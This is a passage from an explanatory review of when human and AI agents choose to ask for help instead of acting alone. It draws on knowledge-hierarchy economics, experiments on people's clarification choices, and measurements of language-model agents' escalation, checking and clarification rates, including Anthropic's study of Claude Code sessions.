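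*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents that can be either workers or specialists. A worker with knowledge z solves a share z of its problems and refers the rest to a specialist. Each request takes up a fraction h of the specialist's time, whether or not the specialist knows the answer, so one specialist can support 1/[h(1 − z)] workers. The table applies this formula to AI workers supported by a person who can solve 99% of all problems, with h = 0.1.

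| Problems the agent solves | Ask rate | Agents per person | Requests per person | Chance that the person can solve a referred problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 200 | 10 | 80% |
| 98% | 2% | 500 | 10 | 50% |

Each agent asks for help less often as it improves, but the person's workload stays the same because the firm gives the person more agents to support. The requests also become less useful. Problems in this model differ only in difficulty, so an improving agent solves the easier ones it used to refer, and the ones it still refers are those the person is also most likely to fail to solve.

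That last effect is weaker if people and machines know different things. *The Turing Valley* (2024) studies hierarchies in which machines try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to people. Knowledge has several dimensions, so a person may easily solve a problem that a very capable machine could not.

Ide and Talamàs also assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. There are then more AI agents than people can support, so some agents work alone and never ask, however useful an answer would be. If AI agents become as knowledgeable as today's specialists, the direction of asking partly reverses, and the least knowledgeable people take their problems to the AI.

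The query cost works in these models much as it does in the folder example. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) says that better communication technology lets experts deal with more problems, so workers' own knowledge matters less. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) found that easier learning affects how firms organize in the opposite way to better communication. An agent should likewise ask more when questions become easier to answer, and less when it can find things out for itself.

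Some evidence supports the economic theory. In US law firms, for instance, more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams. But this evidence concerns how firms are structured, not whether workers refer the right problems. The models also leave out the most dangerous cases, in which an agent does harm without realizing it. For example, the folder agent may delete a folder that someone needs and believe it has done well. In the models, a worker always knows when it has failed to solve a problem, and a failure produces nothing.

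### Do people ask when the models say they should?

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested how people respond to uncertainty and to the cost of the alternatives. In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. There were four or eight drinks, and the customer was either equally likely to want each of two kinds or almost certain to want one particular kind.

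With eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they listed all the drinks more often instead. Listing every drink is a safe fallback because the list always includes what the customer wants. As the models predict, people turned to questions when listing every drink was laborious.

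The researchers explain these choices by expected regret, which equals the value of perfect information. They score a short list of the right kind as 1 and of the wrong kind as 0, and a complete list as 1 minus a penalty for its length. The probability of asking then rises along a smooth curve with the expected regret of the best available reply. Putting the average fitted values into their formula gives roughly these predictions:

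| Situation | Expected regret of the best reply | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, customer equally likely to want either kind | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, preference almost certain | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, in both cases | 0.11 | 44% |

This model fitted the choices significantly better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the length of the list. Someone who followed the decision rule exactly would always ask above some threshold and never below it, but the fitted curve rises gently. People may be somewhat more decisive than the curve suggests, because the researchers capped its steepness in advance and the range of plausible values extends to the cap.

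In the second experiment, 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. The kitchen had one, two or three closed cabinets. In other scenarios, the possible mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

| Change in the scenario | Change in rating for asking | Change in rating for acting |
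|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to some | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From some uncertainty to more | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| From a minor mistake to a serious one | +4.5 | −6.6 |

Asking went up in a single step. Tsvilodub and colleagues see this as a sign that any uncertainty at all prompts people to consider a question. But the decision rule could produce the same step. A guess is wrong half the time with two identical cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, so a question worth asking in one kitchen is probably worth asking in the other. Finding the threshold would require scenarios with less doubt, such as one where the pot is 95% likely to be in the left-hand cabinet.

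The seriousness of a mistake had only a small effect, which is harder to reconcile with the models. Opening the wrong cabinet wastes a few seconds, about as long as asking takes, so under the rule there is little reason to ask before opening a cabinet and a strong reason to ask before swinging a sledgehammer. The participants only imagined the damage, which may have weakened the effect. Neither experiment varied how burdensome asking was or how reliable the answer was, so the upper limit on the stakes at which asking is worthwhile remains untested in people.

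### How AI agents respond

Language models also respond in the predicted direction, but unevenly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, and all of them escalated less as the stated accuracy of their predictions rose, although for several the decline was not steady. In Pochampally's matched scenarios, higher stakes reduced the rate at which models acted by between 0 and 65 percentage points.

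Lijo found a much sharper response in an experiment on checking, which raises the same problem as asking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that each contained nine financial figures, and it could look up the source of each figure. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an uncorrected error as 600, so checking all nine was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. In 96% of reviews, the model checked either all nine figures or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked none in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked all nine in just over half, and from 10% upwards it always did.

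The switch came at about the right point because the instructions included both the losses and the error rate. When the stated error rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions included the true rate. An agent's ask rate likewise depends on its estimate of its own competence, which may be very inaccurate.

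Data from agents in everyday use mostly concern task difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

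This fits the prediction that harder assignments raise the ask rate, but it doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have affected the rate. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to seek approval in 11%.

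Anthropic also found that, among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This seems to contradict the earlier figure, but these percentages cover every kind of involvement, including step-by-step approval, which becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. An agent can ask more questions on a long task and still take a larger share of its steps alone.

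There is also weak evidence that people intervene less as an agent becomes more competent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That count excludes questions from the agent, and the staff may have changed how they worked over the same months. The published figures are less informative about stakes, because Anthropic does not break down the agent's questions by how much harm a mistake would do, and only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from customers' agents appeared to be irreversible.
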